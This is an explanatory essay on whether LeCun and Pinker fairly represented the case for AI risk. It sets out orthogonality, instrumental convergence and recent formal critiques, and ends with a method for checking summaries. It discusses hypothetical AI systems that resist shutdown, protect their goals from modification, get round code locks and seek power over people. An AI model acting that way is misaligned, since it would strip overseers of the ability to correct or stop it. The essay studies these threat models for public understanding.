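# Did LeCun and Pinker Misstate the Case for AI Risk? Orthogonality and Instrumental Convergence in Public Debate

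## The two claims and the public exchanges about them

Some AI researchers and philosophers argue that a highly capable artificial intelligence could endanger people even if nobody gave it a hostile motive. Since the mid-2010s, the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker have answered that being intelligent does not make a system want to dominate anyone. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says this does not answer the argument, which never relied on such a desire. LeCun replied in 2019 that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where engineers clever enough to build superintelligent machines would give them moronic objectives and no safeguards.

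Whether a critic has described the case for AI risk fairly is a separate question from whether that case is sound. The case rests largely on two claims, the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, and most of the public dispute is about how they fit together.

### Intelligence and goals

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In this literature, an agent is anything (a person, an animal, a machine) that chooses actions in order to bring something about, and its final goal is what it pursues for its own sake. For example, a locksmith can use his skill to let in a tenant who has lost her keys or to empty her flat while she is away, and getting better at locks will not by itself make him more or less honest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the name from geometry, where orthogonal axes are at right angles, so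 a point can move along one without moving along the other.

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so someone who accepts it can still expect engineers to build machines with harmless goals.

The idea behind the orthogonality thesis is much older than computers. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), Pinker said that what you want and how to get it are logically independent questions. He traced the point to David Hume, who held that reason cannot specify the goals it works for. Russell went back further, to Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means and not about ends. A doctor, for example, does not choose whether to heal. Pinker had made a similar point in 2014, writing that being smart "is not the same as wanting something". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute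 (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, welcomed this as agreement with the orthogonality thesis in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014). The thesis alone gives no particular reason to expect trouble, so the case for AI risk also relies on instrumental convergence.

### Why different goals can call for the same means

Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals give a capable agent reason to seek the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Suppose one person wants to open a bakery and another wants to cross the Atlantic in a small boat. Both have reason to save money and look after their health. Saving is an instrumental goal for them because they pursue it only to help achieve a final goal, so the baker would have much less reason to save if she won a furnished shop in a lottery.

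Elliot Olds, a commenter in a 2019 Facebook discussion that LeCun started, applied this to a machine. In his example, somebody gives a generally intelligent AI the final goal of making as much money as possible in the stock market. The AI has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't trade while off, and a reason to seek power, because power would help it earn more. Nobody has to program in either of these. Olds added that this follows "unless we do something special to counteract this". A forum post, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, preserves the whole discussion.

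MIRI's standard illustration was a machine whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as it can. More hardware yields more digits, so the machine has reason to turn whatever it can reach into hardware. People might interrupt the calculation, perhaps by building a rival AI, so the machine also has reason to remove them as a threat. MIRI claimed that the same reasoning works for almost any goal. It acknowledged two natural objections, that a goal need not call for maximising anything and that a clever enough machine would realise its makers had not meant this. For replies, it referred readers to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

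Bostrom and MIRI had other means in mind besides resources. Self-improvement is useful for nearly any goal, since a more capable agent will usually do better at whatever it is trying to do. Keeping the goal unchanged is also useful, because an agent computing digits of pi will produce few more if it stops caring about pi. An agent therefore has reason to stop outsiders from rewriting its goals. MIRI allowed an exception where the agent strongly trusts whoever is rewriting them, but MIRI did not expect a superhuman AI to trust humans in that way.

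A reason can be outweighed by others, so the would-be baker who has reason to save may still spend the money on her sister's wedding. Much of the later argument between LeCun and Russell was about how strong a machine's instrumental reasons would be and whether its designers could reliably outweigh them with other reasons.

LeCun and Pinker deny that machines would have a dominance drive, a built-in motive to gain power over others of the kind that natural selection produced in some social animals. They argue that humans have this drive because of their evolutionary history, and that there is no reason to expect it in a machine without that history. An agent with a dominance drive seeks power as an end in itself, whereas the pi machine seeks power only as a means of computing digits of pi and would stop seeking it if it no longer helped.

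### Objective functions and value alignment

Engineers usually express a machine's goal as an objective function, a formal statement of what the machine is built or trained to maximise or minimise. In the Facebook discussion, Russell gave the example of software that selects content for a social media site to maximise clickthroughs, the number of times people click on what it shows them. Photo-labelling software has the objective of minimising its total number of errors. Russell pointed out in 2020 that other fields have long worked this way. Control engineers design a controller to minimise a cost function, statisticians begin from a loss function, and the economic theory of rational choice takes a person's preferences as given. Researchers in these fields spend little time on where the function should come from.

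In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, people fix an objective in advance and build a machine to optimise it. He argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that people cannot write down what they want completely and correctly, and that if a machine with superhuman abilities pursued the wrong objective on a global scale, they could not anticipate or prevent the harm.

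LeCun said in 2019 that nearly all AI systems of the time optimised an objective during training and then carried out their task without using that objective, so they could not spontaneously depart from what they had learned. The phrase "built or trained" tends to obscure this difference between training and later operation.

Value alignment means making a machine's objective match what people want. In the social media case, the machine maximises clicks, while its users want something else, such as news, company or entertainment. Russell holds that such software has learned to get clicks by manipulating users' preferences. Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, credits the mathematician Norbert Wiener with an early statement of the worry about alignment. Wiener warned in the mid-twentieth century that a machine able to learn and decide would, like the genie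 in the stories, be under no obligation to decide as we would have.

### The participants

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who ran the research company Self-Aware Systems, set out an early version of the argument from instrumental goals in his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*. Bostrom, the founding director of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the best-known book-length version of the case, *Superintelligence*. Russell held the Smith-Zadeh chair in engineering at Berkeley during the exchanges with LeCun and Pinker. He and Peter Norvig had written the field's leading textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which taught the approach he was now criticising.

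On the other side, LeCun was professor of computer science at New York University and chief AI scientist at Facebook when he wrote *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) with Anthony Zador, professor of neuroscience at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Much of the article's material on animal behaviour is closer to Zador's field than to LeCun's. Pinker was Johnstone Family Professor in the Department of Psychology at Harvard throughout. He already defended the computational theory of mind, the view that thinking is a kind of information processing, so he had no objection in principle to intelligent machines.

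Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, is harder to assign to one side. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton for their research on deep learning (LeCun and Manyika, *Learning Abstractions*, 2026). In 2019 he mediated between LeCun and Russell, and by 2026 he was issuing his own warnings about AI.

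### The exchanges in order

LeCun and Russell answered each other directly in the 2019 Facebook discussion, as did Pinker and Russell in their 2020 conversation. Several of the other items are essays or interviews in which the writer or speaker may not have been consulting any particular opponent's text.

- 14 November 2014: Edge.org, a website where scientists comment on one another's ideas, published a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, *The Myth Of AI* (2014). The site's editor, John Brockman, noted that Bostrom's new book was informing the conversation and invited comments of up to 500 words. Pinker and Russell both contributed, Russell under the title *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). MIRI published its reply to Pinker and two other commenters four days later, and conceded that some of them might be answering arguments they had heard from other people.

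- January 2015: Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. Nearly 200 people sent essays, according to MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015), in response to a prompt that mentioned Bostrom and superintelligence. Pinker's essay was *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015). Omohundro wrote one too, and Omohundro (2015), in *Edge Essay*, recalled that the contributors had not seen each other's answers before submitting their own.

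- March 2017: Vanity Fair published an article by Maureen Dowd in which Russell called LeCun's view of self-preservation in machines "simply and mathematically false". Fortune (2017) was recommending the article to its readers by 27 March.

- 2018 and 2019: Pinker gave a chapter of his book *Enlightenment Now* to existential threats, AI among them. A critic objected that he had wrongly listed Russell among the researchers who dismiss the danger, and Pinker responded in Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). His essay on Wiener came out in 2019 in the collection *Possible Minds*. There he took up the fear of power-hungry machines and the value-alignment problem separately.

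- 26 September 2019: Scientific American published LeCun and Zador's article on its blog network. LeCun posted a link to it on Facebook, and Russell, Bengio, Zador and the AI researcher Francesca Rossi joined the discussion underneath. It was here that Russell set out his example of a robot that fetches coffee, and that LeCun complained that Russell had called him stupid in Vanity Fair.

- 15 June 2020: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released the conversation between Pinker and Russell. Lucas Perry hosted it, and about forty minutes of it deal with whether superintelligent AI threatens human existence.

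- 28 June and 21 July 2022: Pinker debated Scott Aaronson, a specialist in quantum computing who had decided to spend a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, hosted the first round on his blog and followed it with *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022). Their main subject was whether larger language models would lead to general intelligence, but Pinker also criticised the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination".

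- 2026: LeCun and Bengio spoke about the danger in separate appearances. LeCun, by now chief executive of the company AMI Labs, rejected existential scenarios in a lecture at Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September, as reported in Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). The headline of his interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, gives his position two weeks later. He blamed recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the enclosed environments meant to keep software away from outside systems, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. A French report, *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* (2026), paraphrases him as still holding that domination is a biological trait of human evolution and no logical consequence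 of intelligence. Bengio's view that year is plain from the headline of CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

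## What the original argument assumes and how to check a summary of it

LeCun's point that domination is a human trait, not a consequence of intelligence, counts against the case for AI risk only if that case assumes that intelligence leads to domination. Omohundro's 2008 conference paper, a 2012 journal paper by Bostrom, and Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* set out the case at length. Both authors attached conditions to their claims that are easy to leave out of a summary.

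### What Omohundro meant by a drive

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a machine with a harmless goal can still do harm. He defined an artificial intelligence as a system that has goals, looks ahead to the consequences of its actions, and picks the actions it expects to serve those goals best. His example was a robot built to play chess. If the robot works this way, it has the same reasons as the pi machine to stay on and to seek more computing power, which it could get by breaking into other people's machines. Omohundro expected such behaviour unless the designers took special precautions.

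Omohundro defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The definition doesn't require an urge or a feeling. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), he describes them as instrumental subgoals that occur in so many kinds of system that he thought they deserved a common name. He has also called them economic, meaning that a system can go against a drive but loses something by doing so. For example, a shopkeeper may happily go against such a drive by closing on Sundays.

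In a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) objected to Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug that willpower can sometimes resist. He observed that most adults have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to file one. LeCun and Pinker also write about drives and mean the evolved kind, so a reader who knew only the title of Omohundro's paper could easily suppose that he was predicting machines with animal urges.

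Omohundro's descriptions of the outcome encourage the same mistake. In the 2013 piece he wrote that the chess robot would behave like "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess". He also listed domination among the ways a system might get resources from others, along with trade, manipulation, theft and murder. A critic who reports that Omohundro foresaw machines dominating people is therefore right about the prediction, but Omohundro's explanation for it was that "nothing in the simple chess utility function gives a negative weight to murder". (A utility function scores how good each outcome is from the system's point of view.) On this account the robot doesn't value domination for its own sake, and would trade for resources wherever trading worked better.

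Omohundro wrote in the abstract, which he had put on his website by the end of 2007, that the drives appear in "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design" and that "almost all systems" protect their utility functions from modification. He was more emphatic in a ten-minute talk about the paper, Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, where he called it a hopeless task to keep such systems from improving themselves. If engineers locked a system out of its own code, it would treat the lock as another problem to solve. If they gave it a revulsion at changing itself, it might build a second program to do the work instead. He advised accepting self-improvement and concentrating on what the improving systems would be trying to do.

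Omohundro was less categorical about harm. He said the robot causes trouble "unless" somebody designs it very carefully. In 2013 he proposed that designers build in cooperative goals and that societies set up laws and enforcement for autonomous systems, much as they already do to contain human sociopaths. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces the argument to an if-then statement: if the robot's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play when switched off, then it should try to stay on. He had expected people to accept this and start working on safe designs, but he had seen audience members stand up, red in the face, to dispute it.

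He also allowed for exceptions. A system might change its utility function if the function referred to its own contents, if storing it took too much memory, or as a bargaining move. For example, it might come to value retribution and let its rivals know.

The forum post *AI prediction case study 5* divides Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that an AI could end up with these drives, and a strong claim, that it very likely would. It finds strong evidence in his paper for the weak claim, but Omohundro plainly meant the strong one. A summary that says he merely raises a possibility therefore understates his claim. Saying that he calls harm inevitable overstates it, because he wrote that the drives will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

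### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom's paper opens with a warning against projecting human motives onto machines. He borrowed an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, who described old science fiction magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had apparently not considered why a giant insect would be attracted to a human. Bostrom added that an alien would at least have evolved, so it might well care about food and injury, or about loyalty and reputation if its species was social. An artificial mind need not care about any of these for its own sake. LeCun and Pinker later made a very similar point against the case for AI risk. Bostrom made one exception, for a digital copy of a human brain, which might inherit the original's motives. Those could presumably include a drive for dominance, but his argument does not rely on that possibility.

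Bostrom hedged the orthogonality thesis. He said only that intelligence and final goals can be paired freely "in principle", and he qualified both halves of the claim with "more or less". He also noted some minor limits. A very simple system may not have room for complicated goals, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to become stupid might not stay intelligent for long. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A machine might have that skill and lack whatever else full rationality requires, so someone who believes that a fully rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them can still accept the thesis.

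In another footnote, Bostrom said the thesis does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligent machine a goal of their choosing. He did think a machine that valued only the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare, but that is a separate claim about engineering, and denying it would not refute the thesis.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that several "instrumental values" would help with many different final goals in many different situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He named self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. In *Superintelligence*, he changed the many agents to "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents" but otherwise kept the claim the same.

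Each of these instrumental goals has exceptions. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy. An agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises because nobody would otherwise do business with it. Extra intelligence can require more resources than it is worth. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, which swims as a larva, then attaches itself to a rock and digests part of its own brain. Agents that compete with others of similar power, or that lack efficient ways of using raw materials, may not find it worthwhile to gather more.

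He thought a powerful machine with a modest goal could still demand a lot of resources. A machine told to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep checking that there really were 32. Each check would be worth less than the last, but if the machine had nothing better to do and gave up nothing by acquiring more resources, it could go on acquiring them for further checks indefinitely.

Bostrom's conclusion was also conditional. A pi machine might serve people well as long as serving them was the best way to get more digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". He claimed to predict which means such a machine would value, but said its particular actions might be impossible to foresee.

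Bostrom's 2014 book went further and described existential catastrophe as the default outcome of creating a machine superintelligence. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that Bostrom hedged this carefully, writing only that "we can begin to see the outlines of an argument" for fearing such an outcome, and that he never formulated the argument in full. Yudkowsky has been much less guarded, writing that the death of everyone on Earth is the obvious result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions. An accurate summary of Yudkowsky's view may therefore be quite unfair to Bostrom.

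### The five premises

With the gaps filled in from both authors, the argument has five premises.

1. Intelligence and final goals can vary independently.
2. The system plans towards a final goal.
3. For most such goals, survival, resources and keeping the goal are useful means.
4. The goal omits something people need, and no safeguard makes up for the omission.
5. The system is capable enough for its interference with people to succeed.

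Premise 1 is meant to rebut the objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see that its goal was foolish and drop it. Premise 2 limits the argument to a certain kind of machine. Gallow asks why a system could not play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting to do any of it. He sets the question aside, but a critic who presses it is objecting to the argument as originally made. Premise 4 covers the goal and everything around it, including off switches, laws and other machines. Premise 5 is clearest in *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom discussed how the first superintelligent system might gain a decisive advantage over everybody else.

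None of the five is a dominance drive. If the chess robot also enjoyed power, that would be another reason to worry about it, but Omohundro's argument does not require this. Russell made the same point about survival in Scientific American, where he described his coffee-fetching robot's self-preservation as "not innate" and as a logical consequence of having any purpose.

Premises 1 and 3 also don't imply a catastrophe by themselves. Premise 1 is only about which minds are possible, and premise 3 is only about what would be useful to them, so both can be true in a world where nothing goes wrong. More hardware would help a pocket calculator work out pi, but a calculator makes no plans, so premise 2 fails. A planning program on an isolated laptop might have reason to take over a data centre but no means to do it, so premise 5 fails. A highly capable machine might find a city's electricity supply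 useful but leave it alone because its goal gives enough weight to the people who live there, so premise 4 fails.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney, who is fairly sympathetic to the argument, also thinks it needs more than convergence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) lists two further premises. The first is that developers cannot be very confident, before they release a system, that they have trained out the tendency to seek power. The second is that a superhuman system that valued power would be catastrophically dangerous. Tarsney says he isn't sure how much weight to give the whole argument, since aligning such systems reliably may turn out not to be hard.

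Even together, the five assumptions don't guarantee that a machine would interfere with people. Gallow imagines a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Its goal leaves out nearly everything people need, and it may be able to overpower anyone it meets, but hoarding resources would only delay the milk. The conclusion therefore has to be limited to situations in which interfering with people serves the machine's goal better than leaving them alone. Bostrom's remark about the pi machine is limited in this way. Much of the current dispute among philosophers is about how common such situations would be.

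### Is power useful, and would a machine pursue it?

Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence is that certain things would be useful to most agents, "implying" that most agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow accepts that the first claim is plausible for some of the items on Bostrom's list, but denies that the second follows. He says that being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because trying would take too much of his time and would probably fail. A superintelligent machine might find money easier to get, but Gallow replies that a sacrifice is whatever an agent does not want to give up, so anyone who assumes that the machine would sacrifice little is already assuming something about what it wants.

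Gallow then tested the second part mathematically. He imagined a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are unknown. A function D gives a score, D(W), to each way the world could turn out, W. The score is higher the better W satisfies her desires. If she performs an act A, each W has some probability P_A(W), and the expected utility of A is the sum of D(W) × P_A(W) over all possible worlds. Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility. To represent ignorance of her desires, Gallow drew D at random, with no world favoured in advance and each world's score independent of the others.

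In a one-off choice between two acts, such as seizing a power station or leaving it alone, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one if nothing more is known about her. With three or more acts, a small bias appears. The expected utility of an act with uncertain results is an average over many worlds, so it tends to fall near the middle, whereas an act with a certain result gets the full score of a single world, which may be very good or very bad. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected utility of A has standard deviation σ√(ΣP_A(W)²). This equals σ for an act with one certain result and σ/2 for an act spread evenly over four worlds. The act with the wider spread is more often the best of the three, and also more often the worst.

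Sia is therefore biased towards acts that leave less to chance. The bias is modest in Gallow's illustration, where the three acts have probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. It has no direct connection with the items on Bostrom's list. For instance, making herself cleverer might leave more to chance, because she can't foresee what a cleverer version of herself would choose.

This result is less damaging to Bostrom than it may look, because money and computing power are useful mainly for later actions, and a one-off decision leaves no later actions to take. When Gallow considered sequences of decisions, he found two more biases, one towards keeping one's present desires, as Bostrom had conjectured, and one towards acts that leave more choices open later. He denies that keeping choices open is the same as seeking resources or power, though he accepts that they may coincide in particular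 cases. Overall, he judges that these biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's conclusion about catastrophe.

Tarsney is more favourable to Bostrom, partly because he defines power broadly. In his sense, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible final outcomes. Suppose one option leaves open every lottery that another does, and some more. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is then more likely than not to take the wider option. If the wider option extends the range in every direction, an agent that prefers some outcomes to others takes it with probability 1, because whatever lottery is best under the narrower option, the wider one contains another that shifts a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

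Survival fits this definition quite well. An agent that survives can do nothing and get roughly what it would have got if it had been destroyed, and it usually has other options too.

Few real choices are that simple, since most open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney also proved that no complete ranking of situations by power would predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. In one of his cases, an agent faces four possible outcomes. It can rule out one and leave the other three equally likely, or it can raise the chance of one to a half and leave the rest at a sixth each. An agent that is content with any outcome except one should rule that one out, which makes a good result certain instead of 5 in 6. An agent that wants only one outcome should choose the second option, which raises its chances from a third to a half. So we can't tell which option gives an agent more useful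 power without knowing its goals.

Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts most about systems with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since such power makes almost any goal easier to achieve. It may predict rather little about systems with many rivals, for which pursuing power is risky and rules out other things worth having. Premise 3 therefore depends more on premise 5 than Bostrom's short formula suggests.

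Tarsney also distinguishes gaining power from taking it away from others. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would give way to anyone who asked for a different topping, each has complete power over the pizza without having taken any from the rest. Agents become rivals for power when they want different things and will not give way. He leaves the formal conditions for this to later work, so a proof that machines would value power does not yet show that they would disempower people.

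Tarsney and Gallow disagree less about the mathematics than about how high a probability would justify concern. Gallow considers the thesis to have failed for most of the instrumental goals Bostrom lists, because the odds are no better than even. Tarsney says a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is quite enough cause for concern. Neither claims that real systems will have randomly drawn goals, and random goals would be odd because companies train these systems for particular tasks.

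### Keeping the same goal

A separate dispute is whether an agent has reason to keep its final goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that instrumental rationality gives it none. An agent is instrumentally irrational when it has a goal and fails to take a means that the goal requires. Suppose a machine is computing pi on Monday and gives up that goal on Tuesday. It does what the goal requires on Monday, and when it stops computing on Tuesday it no longer has the goal, so it never fails to take a means required by a goal it has.

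One could reply that the machine should have protected its goal on Monday, because digits computed on Tuesday count too. A commenter on the paper made a version of this point on the forum LessWrong. The commenter thought people would probably build AIs that use their current values to judge all future states, since humans are roughly like that and current AIs seem to be a bit like that too. Gallow's Sia also judges a change of desire by the desires she has beforehand, which helps explain why he finds a bias towards keeping them.

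In another reply on LessWrong, the paper's lead author considered an agent that believes some act is wrong. Such an agent might well have reason not to become one that would later do it. But this would be a moral reason, and proponents of instrumental convergence say they rely only on means-end reasoning.

The timing problem seems to be strongest as an objection to the claim that rationality alone makes every agent protect its goals. It is a much weaker objection to a prediction about machines that people have built to pursue goals about the long-run state of the world. Premise 3 can still hold if it is narrowed to those machines. Survival and resources are useful to the pi machine on Monday whether or not it has any reason to protect its goal.

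### How much power, and at what price to others

Even an agent that pursues power may stop well short of causing a catastrophe. The philosopher David Thorstad says that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) therefore asks for evidence of what he calls catastrophic goal pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He targets Joe Carlsmith's six-step version of the argument, which includes explicit premises that alignment is difficult and that there are incentives to build such systems.

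Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states in the journal Philosophy of AI. A state may want power and still not obliterate its competitors, perhaps because it gives at least a little weight to the people who live in them. They say the exact force of convergence arguments is still under investigation.

These objections lead back to premise 4, since Thorstad is no threat to the bank only because he cares about something besides money. He grants that developers will probably get some goals wrong, but a machine that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned without worrying anyone. The argument requires a much larger error, and he thinks simple examples of badly chosen rewards do not show that advanced systems will be that badly misaligned.

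He asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Russell had used this goal to describe a machine that gives everybody tumours to run more trials. GPT-4o said it would not induce tumours, and gave sensible moral reasons. The exchange is decent evidence that developers no longer have to define "harm" in code before a machine can apply the concept. It is weaker evidence about what a system will do when it has a target to meet and the means to act, because premise 1 allows for a machine that understands the moral objection without being motivated by it.

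In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's version of instrumental convergence needs an account of what it means to "promote," or help with, a goal. He examines two kinds of account, one based on probability and the other on fit, and finds that neither supports a dangerous form of convergence.

This work suggests that the weakest part of the argument, as Bostrom worded it, is the step from "useful" to "pursued". Premise 3 claims only usefulness, so it holds up better than his full thesis, but the argument then depends more on premises 4 and 5. If the machine's goal gives no weight to people, and it would lose almost nothing by overriding them, it may have little reason to avoid a useful but harmful action. If either condition fails, we can predict much less from the usefulness of power alone.

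### What a fair summary has to mention

A two-sentence summary of the argument can leave out specific examples, but it should still explain why the machine is supposed to cause harm and under what conditions. It should make clear that the machine seeks power or survival for the sake of some other goal, and that this is likely for a wide range of goals, with possible exceptions. It should also mention that the danger comes from a goal or a set of safeguards that fails to protect people. If the summary covers catastrophe, it also has to mention that the machine would be extremely capable.

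Gallow's and Tarsney's doubts belong in an assessment of whether Bostrom was right, not in a summary of what he claimed in 2012. He argued that certain goals are useful to many agents and that those agents are therefore likely to pursue them. A critic who attributes that whole inference to him has reported him correctly, even if the inference is bad.

### Checking a summary

The following procedure keeps the question of fairness apart from the question of who is right.

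1. Fix the words and the date. Copy the critic's sentences as they appeared, with enough of the surrounding text to show what "this fear" or "these people" refers to. An editor may have written the headline, and a remark in an interview deserves more latitude than an essay the writer had months to revise. The date matters because nobody writing in 2015 could have taken account of Gallow or Tarsney.

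2. Find out whom the critic is addressing. Some pieces name an opponent or link to one. In others the occasion is a guide, as with Edge's 2015 question, whose prompt mentioned Bostrom. If there is no sign of an opponent at all, the critic may be answering films, newspaper stories or questions from audiences.

3. Match the summary to the five premises. For each, note whether the critic states it, implies it, leaves it out or contradicts it. Then note anything the critic has added, such as a dominance drive.

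4. Look for a missing premise elsewhere in the critic's work, first in the rest of the same piece and then in other things the critic wrote at about the same time. If a critic left out premise 4 in a magazine article but had explained it properly in a book the year before, a charge of ignorance fails. The magazine's readers still got an incomplete account.

5. Separate misreporting a premise from denying it. "They assume that nobody will install safeguards" is a report about the proponents, and one can check it against their texts. "Engineers will install safeguards" is a claim about engineers. Some sentences could be either. A critic who writes that machines will have no reason to seek power may be denying premise 3, or may be answering someone who believes in an innate lust for power, and only the context can settle which.

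The second step matters because a critic can be unfair without misquoting anyone. In *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006), the philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin distinguished the familiar straw man, which distorts an opponent's position, from what they called the weak man. In a weak man argument, the critic accurately reports one of the opposition's weakest positions, then proceeds as if refuting it had answered the whole opposition. Bad arguments deserve replies too, so it is fair to refute a foolish newspaper article as long as the critic doesn't treat this as a reply to stronger arguments as well.

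Five verdicts cover the likely results. They apply to particular passages, so a long essay may earn several.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Accurate | The critic conveys the argument of the people addressed, with the conditions that matter to it. |
| Incomplete | What the critic reports is correct, but a premise that readers need in order to follow the argument is missing. |
| Weak target | Somebody does hold the position described, but stronger versions exist, and the critic treats them as refuted too. |
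| Misstated | The critic attributes to the people addressed something they do not hold, or leaves out so much that the argument becomes a different one. |
| Premise rejected | The critic states the argument correctly and denies one of its assumptions. |

Suppose a newspaper columnist wrote this in 2016: "Some experts fear that a superintelligent machine would crave power over us. But intelligence does not bring a craving for power, so we can relax."

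If the column is a review of *Superintelligence*, it misstates the book's argument. The columnist added the craving, and Bostrom had warned readers against projecting such motives onto machines. The columnist offers the second sentence as an objection to Bostrom, but it follows from premise 1 of his own argument.

The columnist might instead have written the same two sentences in reply to an engineer who had said on the radio that clever beings always want to rule. The first sentence would then correctly report the engineer's view. But "we can relax" is a conclusion about superintelligent machines in general, and the columnist would have answered only the engineer, so the verdict would be "weak target". The column would have been accurate if it had concluded only that the engineer was mistaken.

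If the first sentence of the review instead said that the machine "would seek power over us because power helps with almost any goal", it would be correct but incomplete. It would omit three conditions: the machine has a faulty goal, lacks safeguards and is highly capable. Without them, a reader could not tell why the machine's makers would fail to prevent the trouble. If the columnist had stated these conditions two paragraphs earlier, the passage would be accurate in context.

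The last verdict applies when the columnist states the argument correctly and then disagrees with it. The columnist might explain in the review that a highly capable machine could harm people in pursuit of a badly chosen goal unless its makers prevented it, and then add that its makers surely will. This rejects premise 4 without misrepresenting Bostrom, though he might think it far too optimistic.

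## LeCun and Zador's claim that intelligent machines will not want to dominate

LeCun and Zador's article in Scientific American is harder to check than the imaginary columnist's review of *Superintelligence* because they do not say whose argument they are answering. They write about a fear that "people" have and a confusion that "we" fall into. The only real person they name is the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. They do not mention Omohundro, Bostrom or Russell, and they do not discuss instrumental convergence under that name or any other.

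### The steps of the argument

LeCun and Zador begin with HAL, the spaceship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, whose attack on the crew they call "an act of self-preservation", and Skynet, the defence network in *The Terminator*, which becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war. They think films like these have made it almost a natural law of science fiction that a sufficiently intelligent computer will do whatever it must to survive, which will probably include ruling over humanity. They ask, "Why would a sentient AI want to take over the world?" and answer, "It wouldn't."

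LeCun and Zador attribute the fear of intelligent machines to people confusing intelligence with the drive to achieve dominance. The two went together in our own history, because intelligence helped our primate ancestors rise in their groups and reproduce. But LeCun and Zador regard intelligence as one adaptation among many, like sharp claws or the ability to fly, and hold that it does not generate a drive for domination "any more than horns do".

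LeCun and Zador define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, so it helps achieve a goal but does not supply one. Natural selection gave animals the goals of survival and reproduction, as instincts that even the simplest organisms have. AI systems did not go through natural selection and had no need to evolve a survival instinct, so their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". On this account, a machine would want to dominate people only if somebody gave it such a goal. LeCun and Zador conclude that we are unlikely to end up under the thumbs of digital masters "unwittingly".

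LeCun and Zador acknowledged other risks from AI. They thought that people would almost certainly turn it into weapons, and they cited an estimate that it might displace 47 per cent of American jobs in the long run. They expected inequality to grow unless governments adopted new fiscal policies. They also accepted that AI could fail in life-critical applications and that any new technology brings "unknown unknowns". All of this worried them more than an inadvertent takeover. In their worst case, armies of superintelligent robots fight a third world war, but the robots "remain under our command" and humans are to blame.

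### Does intelligence bring a desire for power?

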